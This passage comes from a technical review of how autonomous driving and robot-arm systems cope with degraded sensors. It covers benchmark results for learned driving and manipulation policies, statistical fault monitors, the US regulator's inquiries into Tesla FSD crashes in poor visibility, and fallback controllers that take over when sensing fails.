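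**Vehicle state.** A learned driver can also fail because of how it uses its own motion data. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a first closed-loop trial of a camera-based driver in five simulated scenes. The car hit nothing, but in four scenes it left the road 2.5 to 4.1 seconds after the driver took control. The researchers traced this to the recent history of the car's yaw rate, the speed at which it turns. When a slight turn entered that history, the driver continued it and the turn grew, which is the copycat problem described earlier.

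When the researchers replayed the scenes with the yaw-rate history set to zero, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even where the car had drifted by 5 to 10 degrees. They had not yet tested this change in closed loop. The yaw-rate readings were correct throughout, but a gyroscope with a small constant bias would add a false turn to the history, and a driver that continues its own turns would probably follow it.

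**Delay.** Large driving models can cause delay even when every sensor is on time. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong models that combine a world model with a planner need 340 to 790 milliseconds per decision. At 10 metres a second, a car travels 3.4 to 7.9 metres in that time.

One system splits the work between two processors. A large video model summarizes the recent past once a second, which takes 942 milliseconds. A smaller model chooses an action every 0.1 seconds from the newest images and the latest summary, which is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old. The video model is trained to anticipate the next two seconds, so its summary is still useful until the next one arrives. The system scored 80.30 on Bench2Drive with a delay of 110 milliseconds per decision.

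A hand-written planner could compensate for a known delay more directly. If a car was measured 20 metres ahead half a second ago, and the gap is shrinking by 10 metres a second, the planner can assume the gap is now 15 metres. This works only if the software knows the delay and the other car keeps its speed. Wang and colleagues did not compare their system with such a planner.

### Language-based drivers and corrupted images

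Some recent end-to-end drivers use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs the planned trajectory as text. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares such drivers with UniAD and a similar model, VAD, on its own benchmark, RoboDriveBench. The benchmark consists of 5,689 recorded nuScenes frames with simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain or motion blur, each at three levels. The test is open loop and includes no hand-written planner.

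The table gives the share of planned trajectories that would hit something within three seconds. The middle column is an average over the six corruptions.

| Driver | Language-based | Clean images | Corrupted images | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13% | 0.65% | 1.18% (motion blur) |
| VAD | No | 0.22% | 0.52% | 0.89% (snow) |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29% | 0.45% | 0.50% (darkness) |
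| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58% | 0.56% | 0.58% (snow) |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | Yes | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.31% (darkness) |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | Yes | 0.14% | 0.18% | 0.25% (darkness) |

Liao and colleagues' own language-based driver had the lowest collision rates under sensor corruption, even with cameras alone. They conclude that language-based drivers are more robust to corruption, but the evidence for such drivers in general is weaker. OpenEMMA's collision rate hardly changed, but it was already high with clean images, and VAD still had a slightly lower rate under corruption. DriveVLM was only a little better than VAD. The researchers also reconstructed DriveVLM and OpenEMMA themselves from published descriptions.

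Another possible explanation is that some language-based drivers make little use of their cameras. OpenEMMA receives the car's speed and curvature over the past five seconds, and DriveVLM receives the car's path over the past two seconds. On nuScenes, a planner can come close to the human driver's path just by continuing the car's current motion. If OpenEMMA mostly does this, corrupted images would have little effect on it. A closed-loop test could show whether it does.

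Language-based drivers can also fail through their text input. When Liao and colleagues deleted words from the prompt to imitate lost data, the collision rate of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM rose from 0.18% to 1.10%, far more than under any image corruption. Malicious text made the same driver produce invalid output for about half the frames.

### When the fault covers the hazard

RoboDriveBench corrupts the whole image, but mud or low sun may hide just one part, and the harm depends on what is hidden. Guo and Song selected 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. They placed simulated dirt or glare either over this hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image, and checked each planned trajectory against the hazard's recorded movement. These tests are also open loop and include only learned drivers, all of them language-based.

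The table shows how each fault changed the collision rate (in percentage points) and the distance covered by the five-second plan. With clean images, AutoVLA's collision rate was 16.1% and Qwen-Drive's was 2.4%. Asterisks mark changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Fault | AutoVLA: collisions | AutoVLA: distance | Qwen-Drive: collisions | Qwen-Drive: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt over the hazard | +4.8* | +0.64 m* | +0.6 | −1.10 m* |
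| Dirt elsewhere | +0.7 | −0.03 m | −0.1 | +0.02 m |
| Severe glare over the hazard | +4.8* | +0.85 m* | +0.7 | −0.59 m* |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | −0.4 | +0.15 m | +2.8* | +0.41 m* |
| Fog | +4.1* | +0.07 m | +8.7* | +0.23 m* |

Dirt significantly harmed AutoVLA's driving only when it covered the hazard, and moderate glare showed the same pattern. In 92% of the scenes where dirt caused a new collision, AutoVLA planned to go further than it did with the clean image, by an average of 5.4 metres. It had apparently treated the hidden part of the road as empty, much as the simulated robot's path planner treats unobserved cells as free. A third driver, Impromptu-VLA, also planned to go further when dirt hid the hazard.

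When its view of the hazard was blocked, Qwen-Drive planned to travel a shorter distance, which kept its collision rate almost unchanged by day but not at night. On real night recordings, its collision rate was 9.0 points higher with dirt over the hazard than with dirt elsewhere, even though it again planned a shorter distance. Moderate glare away from the hazard also raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 2.8 points, although Guo and Song write that a fault there leaves the plan unchanged. The fog result is also uncertain, because fog did not significantly affect either driver in a separate set of 599 scenes.

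These collision rates measure how often a single plan would hit something, not how often the car would crash. Most collisions in AutoVLA's plans from clean images happened because the plan continued towards a stationary car that the human driver had stopped behind, with contact at a median of 4.5 seconds. A car on the road would replan many times before then. The changes in the table show that a hidden hazard alters the plan, but only a closed-loop test could measure how often the car would brake in time.

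Earlier images can provide some protection when the newest one is degraded. AutoVLA uses four images from the past second and a half. Its collision rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9% when severe glare covered the hazard in all four images, but to 16.6% when glare affected only the newest one.

Guo and Song used this to design a hand-written repair step that runs before the learned driver. It compares each new image with the last clean one and looks for areas that are newly saturated or have lost their texture. It fills small damaged areas from the clean image, and if more than a quarter of the new image is damaged, it uses the clean image instead. On the separate set of scenes, with dirt over the hazard, an improved version that also removes haze lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 25.6% to 21.5% and Qwen-Drive's from 13.4% to 7.3%. Two neural networks for general image restoration did not help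 AutoVLA, and lowered Qwen-Drive's rate only to 11.5% and 12.5%. They use only the current image, which doesn't show what the dirt covers.

The repair replaces the driver's obscured view with an image that is two seconds old. At the median speed in the original 691 scenes, 1.9 metres a second, the car moves about 4 metres in that time. At 50 kilometres an hour it would move 28 metres. A pedestrian who had stepped into the road since the last clean image would not appear in it.

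## How well do general-purpose robot arm policies withstand degraded sensing?

The success rates of the better general-purpose robot arm policies fall by about 10 to 20 percentage points in blur or fog, but many policies lose far more when a camera is repositioned. These figures come from large simulation benchmarks that include no hand-engineered pipeline.

Most of these policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that receive camera images, a written instruction and usually the arm's joint positions, and output the arm's next movements. Developers typically take a model pretrained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations. π0.5-DROID, for example, learned from 350 hours of demonstrations. Fifteen times a second, it receives one image from a wrist camera and one from an external camera, and outputs the next 15 commands.

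A hand-written sequence instead detects the object, estimates its pose, plans a path, and grasps. In *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a modern hybrid of this kind, pretrained networks estimate depth, identify objects and propose grasps, and a planner searches for a collision-free movement. The system takes one stereo image, then carries out the whole plan without taking another. It had a higher average success rate than π0.5-DROID, but on ordinary tasks that did not test degraded sensing.

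### Blurred images and moved cameras

LIBERO is a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks for one arm, and many recent VLAs complete more than 90% of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks under seven types of disturbance. Its "sensor noise" category includes fog, three kinds of blur, and distortion like that of textured glass, but no random pixel noise. Its camera category includes moving the external camera up to twice as far away, swinging it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees.

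| Model | Undisturbed | Blur, fog or distortion | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 15.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 1.1% |

All ten models lost more from the moved camera, an average of 62 points compared with 40. But the two disturbances have no common scale, so heavy blur could still do more harm than a small camera shift.

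Wrist cameras helped a great deal, partly because the test never moved them. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks.

The sharpest contrast comes from w²VLA, a small model described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026). It completed 88.6% of tasks undisturbed, 88.1% with the image faults and 9.8% with a moved camera. The model receives a heatmap marking the target object in each image and learns which hand movement goes with each image location. After the camera moves, the same image location corresponds to a different place on the table.

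The heatmaps in this test came from the simulator's own record of the objects' positions, so blur could not affect them, and the 88.1% is higher than it would be on a real robot. The model still failed nine times out of ten with a moved camera, even though it had the object's exact location in the image. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest converting the heatmap into three-dimensional positions relative to the robot's base, as a classical pipeline would.

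Newer models tolerate camera movement better, but a model can score high overall and still do much worse with a moved camera. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% over all seven disturbances and 77.2% with a moved camera, for a model trained on none of them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall but only 60.9% with a moved camera. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 69.7% by expressing movements relative to a local frame that it infers from its observations, rather than to fixed world axes.

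### Changing only the hardware

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed eleven properties of the robot and its set-up, each at five levels of severity. Average success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The table gives success rates, averaged over all five levels, for the properties most closely related to sensing and timing. The third column gives the mean for the eight models that ran every task.

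| Change | Range | Eight models | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| External camera moved | 5–50° around the scene | 51% | 59% | 79% | 30% |
| External camera turned | 2–25° | 61% | 70% | 87% | 33% |
| Control rate | 5–100 Hz instead of 20 | 63% | 66% | 65% | 56% |
| Robot base moved | 1–15 cm and 2–25° | 66% | 59% | 61% | 86% |
| Commands rotated (miscalibration) | 2–25° | 68% | 67% | 66% | 97% |
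| Wrist camera moved | 2–30 mm and 1–15° | 77% | 73% | 72% | 82% |
| Noise in reported hand pose | 2–50 mm and 0.5–8° | 92% | 96% | 97% | 93% |

Moving the external camera did the most harm in general, but moving the wrist camera hurt π0.5, the best model overall, more than any other change, lowering its success rate from 97% to 67%.

OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT with further training on the disturbances in LIBERO-Plus. That training raised success by 17 to 20 points when the external camera moved or turned. It made almost no difference under faults that leave the images unchanged, such as rotated commands or a different control rate. It also did not help when the wrist camera moved, even though that changes the images. The training apparently helps mainly with the kinds of faults it included.

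Other results are similar. Training on disturbed data raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus, but the training views were only about 5 degrees away from the test views. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on corrupted images and instructions. π0 gained 16.5 points on the kinds of corruption used in training and 5.6 on others. For OpenVLA-OFT, the two gains were nearly equal (14.5 and 13.8).

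X-VLA's performance barely dropped when its commands were rotated. The model outputs the position the hand should reach, while most of the others output small steps from the current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the controller keep correcting the remaining error. This works if miscalibration distorts only the path to the goal, but if it shifted the goal itself, the controller would move the hand to the wrong place.

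### Does noise in the hand's position matter?

Noise in the reported hand pose did almost no harm in LIBERO-RIG, presumably because the arm was visible in the models' images. Malili's policies, by contrast, relied on the hand's position to locate the object. The same noise did far more harm inside the conventional controller that carries out the commands, where 2 centimetres of noise in the state estimate cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96% to 47%.

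Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *LIBERO-MOR*. They tested seven models with 22 disturbances and found that noise in the hand's pose was the second most harmful, after blocking part of the view. Models kept an average of 39% of their clean score with pose noise and 33% with a partly blocked view. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 were tested in both benchmarks. Each kept at most 51% of its clean score under pose noise in LIBERO-MOR but lost nothing noticeable in LIBERO-RIG.

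Stronger noise cannot easily explain the difference for OpenVLA-OFT, because Cui and colleagues completely corrupted its reported pose on one set of tasks without lowering its success. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or supplied the readings to it differently. LIBERO-MOR also shows large losses from some very mild faults. One model kept about 68% of its clean score at all three levels of motion blur. Because the loss didn't grow with the blur, something else may have differed between the clean and disturbed runs.

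This problem affects comparisons within LIBERO-MOR less. OpenVLA-OFT kept 61% of its clean score under the mildest motion blur but 2% under the strongest. UniVLA kept more than half of its clean score with random pixel noise but 2% with motion blur. Delayed commands hurt every model more than dropped commands did, which is consistent with LIBERO-RIG, where changing the control rate also hurt performance.

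Real faults can also occur together. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve VLAs with selected combinations of disturbances. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three. These models averaged 22.3% on the benchmark's separate test of new tasks, so the low scores partly reflect how hard its tasks are. LIBERO-Plus also found combined disturbances more harmful, with pairs hurting OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than their separate effects predicted.

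### Calibration error in a classical grasping pipeline

The four benchmarks compare only learned policies, so they cannot show whether a classical pipeline would do better. No published study appears to have tested one under the same disturbances. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) tests a planner on LIBERO-Plus, but the planner calls a VLA to move the arm, so it is a hybrid.

The effect of a calibration error on a classical pipeline is easier to predict, because the calibration enters through a single equation. For a camera on the robot's wrist, the object's position is

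*p*(world) = *T*(hand) · *T*(camera) · *p*(camera)

Here *p*(camera) is the position the camera measures, *T*(camera) is the camera's pose relative to the hand, and *T*(hand) is the hand's pose, computed from the joint angles. Engineers measure *T*(camera) in advance, a step called hand-eye calibration. A 10-millimetre error in that measurement puts the object's computed position off by 10 millimetres, and a 2-degree error adds another 17 millimetres for an object 50 centimetres away.

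Suppose the gripper opens to 85 millimetres and has to grasp a box 60 millimetres wide. It has 12.5 millimetres to spare on each side, so a combined error of 27 millimetres could drive a finger into the box, even if the detector and planner both worked correctly. *Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty* (2024) calculates the probability that a grasp will succeed by simulating which pose errors it can tolerate, then adding up the estimated probability of those errors.

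Experiments on physical robots confirm that some grasps tolerate little error. In *GRASPA 1.0* (2020), a robot with well-planned grasps picked up one object only once in five attempts, which the paper attributes to poor camera calibration in that part of the workspace. In *MAT* (2019), a deliberate 5-centimetre offset reduced a vision-only grasping system's success to between 20% and 26%, while a learned policy with touch sensors stayed above 90%. LEGO bricks allow much less error. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), success without visual feedback dropped sharply once the error exceeded 0.8 millimetres, but a camera in the gripper's finger kept success at 100% for errors up to 2 millimetres.

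Visual feedback helps because the robot can measure the gap between gripper and object directly. *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) locates both in the same image and subtracts one position from the other. An error in the camera's assumed position shifts both equally, so it cancels out. An error in the camera's assumed angle still has an effect, but the effect shrinks as the gripper nears the object. A two-degree angle error causes a position error of 7 millimetres when the gripper is 20 centimetres away and 0.7 millimetres at 2 centimetres.

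The system's control law is hand-written, but a pretrained network detects the objects. One arm carries the camera and, when something blocks its view, looks for a better one while the other arm pauses. The system grasped successfully in 94% of trials, compared with 64% with a fixed camera. Both versions subtract positions in the same way, so the gain comes from the better view rather than from cancelling calibration errors.

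Some VLAs also receive the camera's calibration as an input, and errors in it lower their success only slightly. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), typical errors of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees along each axis lowered success from 52.6% to 50.4%. In *G³VLA* (2026), errors of up to 1 centimetre and 1 degree lowered success by less than half a point, and random calibration values lowered it by 6 to 8 points. These models use the calibration as one source of information among several, while the classical equation depends on it entirely.

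Moving the camera shifts the advantage to classical pipelines, because an engineer can measure the new pose and update one entry. Many VLAs may need retraining, as the end-to-end home robot did for its new camera.

### Following a plan when the camera fails

A robot that uses every new image can correct its mistakes, but each bad image can cause new ones. If the robot instead computes a complete movement at the start, later camera faults do not affect it, but it misses later changes in the scene.

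Han, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Going with the Flow*, propose a learned model that can do either. It combines the robot's commands and features of the image into one long list of numbers, *z*, and predicts each step from the previous one with a learned matrix *K*:

*z*(*t* + 1) = *K* · *z*(*t*)

This is called a Koopman model. Starting from the first image, repeatedly multiplying by *K* gives the entire movement and a prediction of what the camera should see. If the observed image features suddenly differ from the prediction, the software makes a new plan.

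In seven simulated tasks, the researchers blacked out the camera images of a diffusion policy and ACT, two types of policy that keep reacting to new images. Success rates often fell sharply, and earlier blackouts did more harm. In a door-opening task, the success rate rose, but only because the policy exploited unrealistic behaviour in the simulator.

Han and colleagues did not run their own model in this test because it can finish a movement without further images. This design gives it an advantage, but the test did not measure that advantage. A bad first image would still spoil the whole plan. With replanning switched on, a blackout might also look like a change in the scene and trigger a new plan based on a black image.

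When the object or the goal moved during the task, the Koopman model succeeded in 58% of 210 runs, and the diffusion policy and ACT in 41% each. The Koopman model detected the change in 88% of runs, so most of its failures came after detection, when it had to recover from situations missing from its demonstrations.

Results varied by task, which the average does not show. On tasks that involved moving a bucket, a laptop or a toilet, the diffusion policy and ACT each succeeded in 58 of 90 runs, and the Koopman model succeeded in 39. ACT also did better than the Koopman model on a physical robot without deliberate disturbances (92.5% against 85%), although the Koopman model moved much more smoothly.

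TiPToP, a system with an explicit planner, relies on a single image of the scene. Shen and colleagues traced most of its failures to unstable grasps during execution, when the robot no longer observes the scene and cannot correct for an object slipping.

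## Can a system tell that its sensors are failing, and what should take over?

A system can detect many sensor failures, but only if it has something to compare the sensor's readings with, such as a prediction, a second sensor or examples of earlier faults. A runtime monitor is a component that makes such checks during operation. Its alarm is useful only if a person or a simpler controller can take over in time. In a group of Tesla crashes under investigation in the United States, the alarm came just before impact or not at all.

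### Comparing a reading with its prediction

A classical estimator already computes most of what an alarm needs. The gate described earlier divides the squared surprise, *z* − *x*, by its predicted variance. The same number, called the normalized squared surprise, can trigger an alarm:

*d*² = (*z* − *x*)²/(*P*⁻ + *R*)

If the filter's settings are right and the errors are Gaussian, *d*² averages 1 and follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *d*² then exceeds 3.84 for 5% of readings, 6.63 for 1% and 10.83 for 0.1%, so the designer picks an acceptable false-alarm rate and looks up the threshold.

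In the corridor example, *P*⁻ + *R* is 0.066 square metres. Suppose the filter predicts a reading of 12.00 metres. A reading of 12.60 gives 0.36/0.066 = 5.5, which is below 10.83 and raises no alarm. A reading of 12.90 gives 0.81/0.066 = 12.3, which raises an alarm. For a sensor that reports two numbers at once, the distribution has two degrees of freedom, and the threshold for one false alarm in a thousand rises to 13.82.

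A single reading is weak evidence that a sensor has become noisier. Dirt on the corridor sensor raises the average *d*² from 1 to 7, but only about one reading in five exceeds 10.83. Summing *d*² over ten readings works better. With a good sensor, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 29.6 once in a thousand times, while with the dirty sensor it averages about 71.

The table compares the two tests at three thresholds, assuming ten readings a second and independent surprises. "Detected" is the share of tests that raise an alarm when the sensor is dirty.

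| Chance of a false alarm per test | One reading: false alarms per hour | One reading: detected | Ten readings: false alarms per hour | Ten readings: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 33% | 36 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 22% | 3.6 | 94% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 14% | 0.4 | 89% |

In both tests, a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed faults. The ten-reading test balances these errors better for lasting faults, but it takes one second to respond and can miss an isolated bad reading. One reading with a *d*² of 12 among nine ordinary ones brings the total to about 21, well below the threshold.

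Some faults pass both tests. The filter gradually absorbs a constant bias, as explained earlier, and a slow drift may never cause a large surprise. If the corridor sensor drifts by 1 centimetre per reading, the estimate trails the drift by about 2.6 centimetres, and the average *d*² rises only from 1 to 1.01. After 30 seconds, the robot's estimated position is 3 metres off and the alarm has still not gone off.

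A frozen sensor can make the surprises too small. In the corridor filter, which expects the robot to stay roughly where it is, ten repeated readings give an average total of about 0.6. A working sensor gives a total below 1.48 only one time in a thousand. Many systems check only an upper threshold, but adding a lower one would detect this fault.

The test also can't identify why a measurement disagrees with the prediction. A slipping wheel makes the prediction wrong, so *d*² rises even though the sensor is working correctly. The thresholds are only as reliable as the filter's noise settings, which are often wrong.

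### Detectors for learned policies

Most learned policies don't predict the next reading, so they need a separate detector. World models do predict it, and the system described in an earlier section that ignored surprising sensors used one. Designers commonly choose among four methods for the detector.

**Ensemble disagreement.** The designer trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and measures how much their outputs differ. Five copies that propose steering angles of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees have a standard deviation of 0.16 degrees. If an unfamiliar image makes them propose −6, 0, 2, 5 and 9 degrees, the standard deviation rises to 5.6. But the copies learned from the same data and can make the same mistake. If all five treat a muddy patch of the image as empty road, their outputs will be similar and the system won't detect the error. Running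 five copies also takes about five times the computing power of running one.

**Distance from training features.** A network turns each image into a list of internal features. The designer records their mean μ and covariance Σ over the training images, then scores a new image's features *f* by the squared Mahalanobis distance:

(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

For a single feature, this is the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance, the same form as *d*². A feature that averages 4 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 25 when its value is 6.5. However, features are rarely Gaussian, so the designer has to set the threshold from recorded data instead of a chi-squared table. This method also misses any fault that does not change the network's features.

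**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder network compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on clean images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a high error can signal a bad image. But thick fog or a black frame contains so little detail that the error can be lower than for a clear view of a busy street.

**A trained image-quality classifier** learns from labelled examples of glare, fog, dirt and clean images. It is the only one of the four that identifies the type of fault, which helps in choosing a response. It may miss faults that nobody labelled, and the right label depends on the task, since haze that hides a pedestrian 80 metres away matters on a motorway but hardly at all in a car park.

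The first three methods detect unfamiliar inputs rather than danger. An unusually coloured house may set off the alarm even if the policy can drive past it without trouble. When applied to single images, none of the four methods would detect a camera that keeps repeating its last good frame.

Because serious faults are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault affects one minute of driving in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of faulty minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of clean ones. In a million minutes it raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A driver who hears a hundred false alarms for each real one will soon stop reacting, so designers are under pressure to raise the threshold or soften the alert.

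### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires human supervision. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility.

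The regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death, and the agency was examining six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) narrows the suspected defect to a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect that the cameras' view has degraded and to warn the driver. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

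Tesla developed this detection system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD failed along with the detection system, either losing track of a vehicle ahead or never detecting it.

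Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, so the agency suspects there were more.

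In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including questions about two detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each detector, the agency asked for the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These questions suggest that both detectors are trained classifiers, and the answers would show where Tesla set the trade-off described above. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view, and how long after that it alerts the driver.

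The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, a car moving at 25 metres a second travels 75 metres in that time.

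Most of Tesla's defence is not public. In its December 2024 letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret "in perpetuity", arguing that details of how FSD works in poor visibility would help competitors. Tesla's answers to the 2026 letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the account of each crash and the list of software changes. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have sought a recall or closed the case.

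The FSD version in each crash car is not publicly known because it is one of the delayed answers. The version matters because FSD changed a great deal over this period. Tesla's release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, describe replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single end-to-end network. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, so that car was probably running an earlier version, with much of its planning code written by hand. Later crashes may have involved either design.

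The case concerns the detection of degraded cameras, and both designs depended on the same cameras, so it is not evidence that learned driving is better or worse than hand-written driving. The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars drove on FSD in glare or fog.

### The opposite error: braking for nothing

A second inquiry concerned false alarms that triggered the brakes. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars whose driver-assistance systems suddenly slowed them on an open road. Drivers typically reported that at highway speed the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates and identified no collisions.

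The agency closed this inquiry at the end of June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure did not mean that no defect existed. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

A false alarm was far less harmful here than a missed failure. Drivers noticed the braking at once and usually corrected it by pressing the accelerator, but a driver whose car fails to detect an obstacle gets no such signal. These cars braked for objects that were not there, which is only loosely comparable to a false visibility alarm because the two functions differ. Hard braking could also cause a rear-end collision in denser traffic.

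The two problems may still be connected. NHTSA found that some of the unexpected braking was consistent with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, the same change that led Tesla to build the visibility alarm. Making software less likely to brake for shadows can also make it slower to brake for a real but indistinct object. The July letter asks Tesla for every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and for any effect those updates had on missed detections.

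### Handing control to something simpler

After an alarm, the simplest response is often to switch to a less capable but better understood controller. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this without judging whether the main controller is working properly. A complex controller normally runs the machine. At every cycle, a decision module checks whether a simple, verified controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over next, and switches to it before a safe takeover becomes impossible.

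Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed *v*, its backup controller brakes at *a*, and the module checks every τ seconds. The robot can still stop as long as its distance from the wall is more than

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 2 metres a second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is 1.2 metres, including the distance travelled between checks. The module overrides the complex controller at that distance whatever the controller commands, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers have to verify only the braking and the switch.

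However, the module relies on the measured distance. If the range sensor can overestimate the distance by up to 30 centimetres, the switching distance should be 1.5 metres. If the reading freezes at 3 metres, the module never switches and the robot hits the wall. Simplex protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against faults in the shared state estimate.

For a vehicle with no attentive driver, the usual last resort is a minimal-risk stop, an automatic stop in the safest place it can reach. This requires some working sensors. A car at 30 metres a second that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. If it has lost its cameras and its heading estimate is one degree off, it ends up 2.6 metres to the side of its intended path, which could put it in the next lane. Harder braking shortens the distance it travels without cameras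 but gives the traffic behind less time to react, and a car standing on a motorway in fog is itself a hazard.

Reducing speed is a milder response, so a false alarm is less disruptive. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from 72 kilometres an hour, and within 20 metres from about 43. Software that estimates how far away the sensors can detect obstacles could limit the car's speed so that it can stop within that distance.

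### Rules that check a learned plan

A guard can also let the learned driver continue and correct only its worst plans. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, did this for a public end-to-end driver called Latent TransFuser (LTF). Every half second, LTF takes two front-camera images and outputs a planned path and a top-down map of the road and other vehicles. Their system, GuardLTF, leaves LTF itself unchanged and adds rules:

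- hold a standing car until the vehicle in front moves away
- stop behind a slower vehicle or a crossing road user
- replace any plan that leaves the road shown on LTF's map.

GuardLTF also has a learned part, a second copy of the network's final stage retrained to plan paths that stay 15 centimetres inside the road edge. The rules choose between this copy's plan and the original stage's plan.

The closed-loop test used five-second scenes in a simulator that renders camera images from recorded drives. A scene scores 0 if the car is at fault in a collision, leaves the road, or strays too far from the human driver's path. Otherwise the score is the car's progress relative to the human's. On 1,000 hidden test scenes, GuardLTF raised the mean score from 0.9205 to 0.9763. The table also gives results from 3,625 validation scenes, where an "incident" is an at-fault collision or a road exit.

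| Version | Validation: incidents | Validation: mean score | Test: mean score | Test: km per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF alone | 103 | 0.936 | 0.9205 | 0.83 |
| Basic rules | 90 | 0.924 | 0.9711 | 1.96 |
| Basic rules and first retrained stage | 57 | 0.933 | not given | not given |
| The same, with more rules for following vehicles | 58 | 0.934 | 0.9751 | 3.55 |
| Full GuardLTF | 45 | 0.957 | 0.9763 | 2.28 |

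On the validation scenes, most of the safety gain came from learning. The basic rules removed 13 incidents, while the two rounds of retraining removed 33 and then 13. The basic rules also lowered the mean score, because cars they held at a standstill fell behind human drivers who had set off. Extra rules that let cars creep forward on a clear road later recovered this loss without adding an incident.

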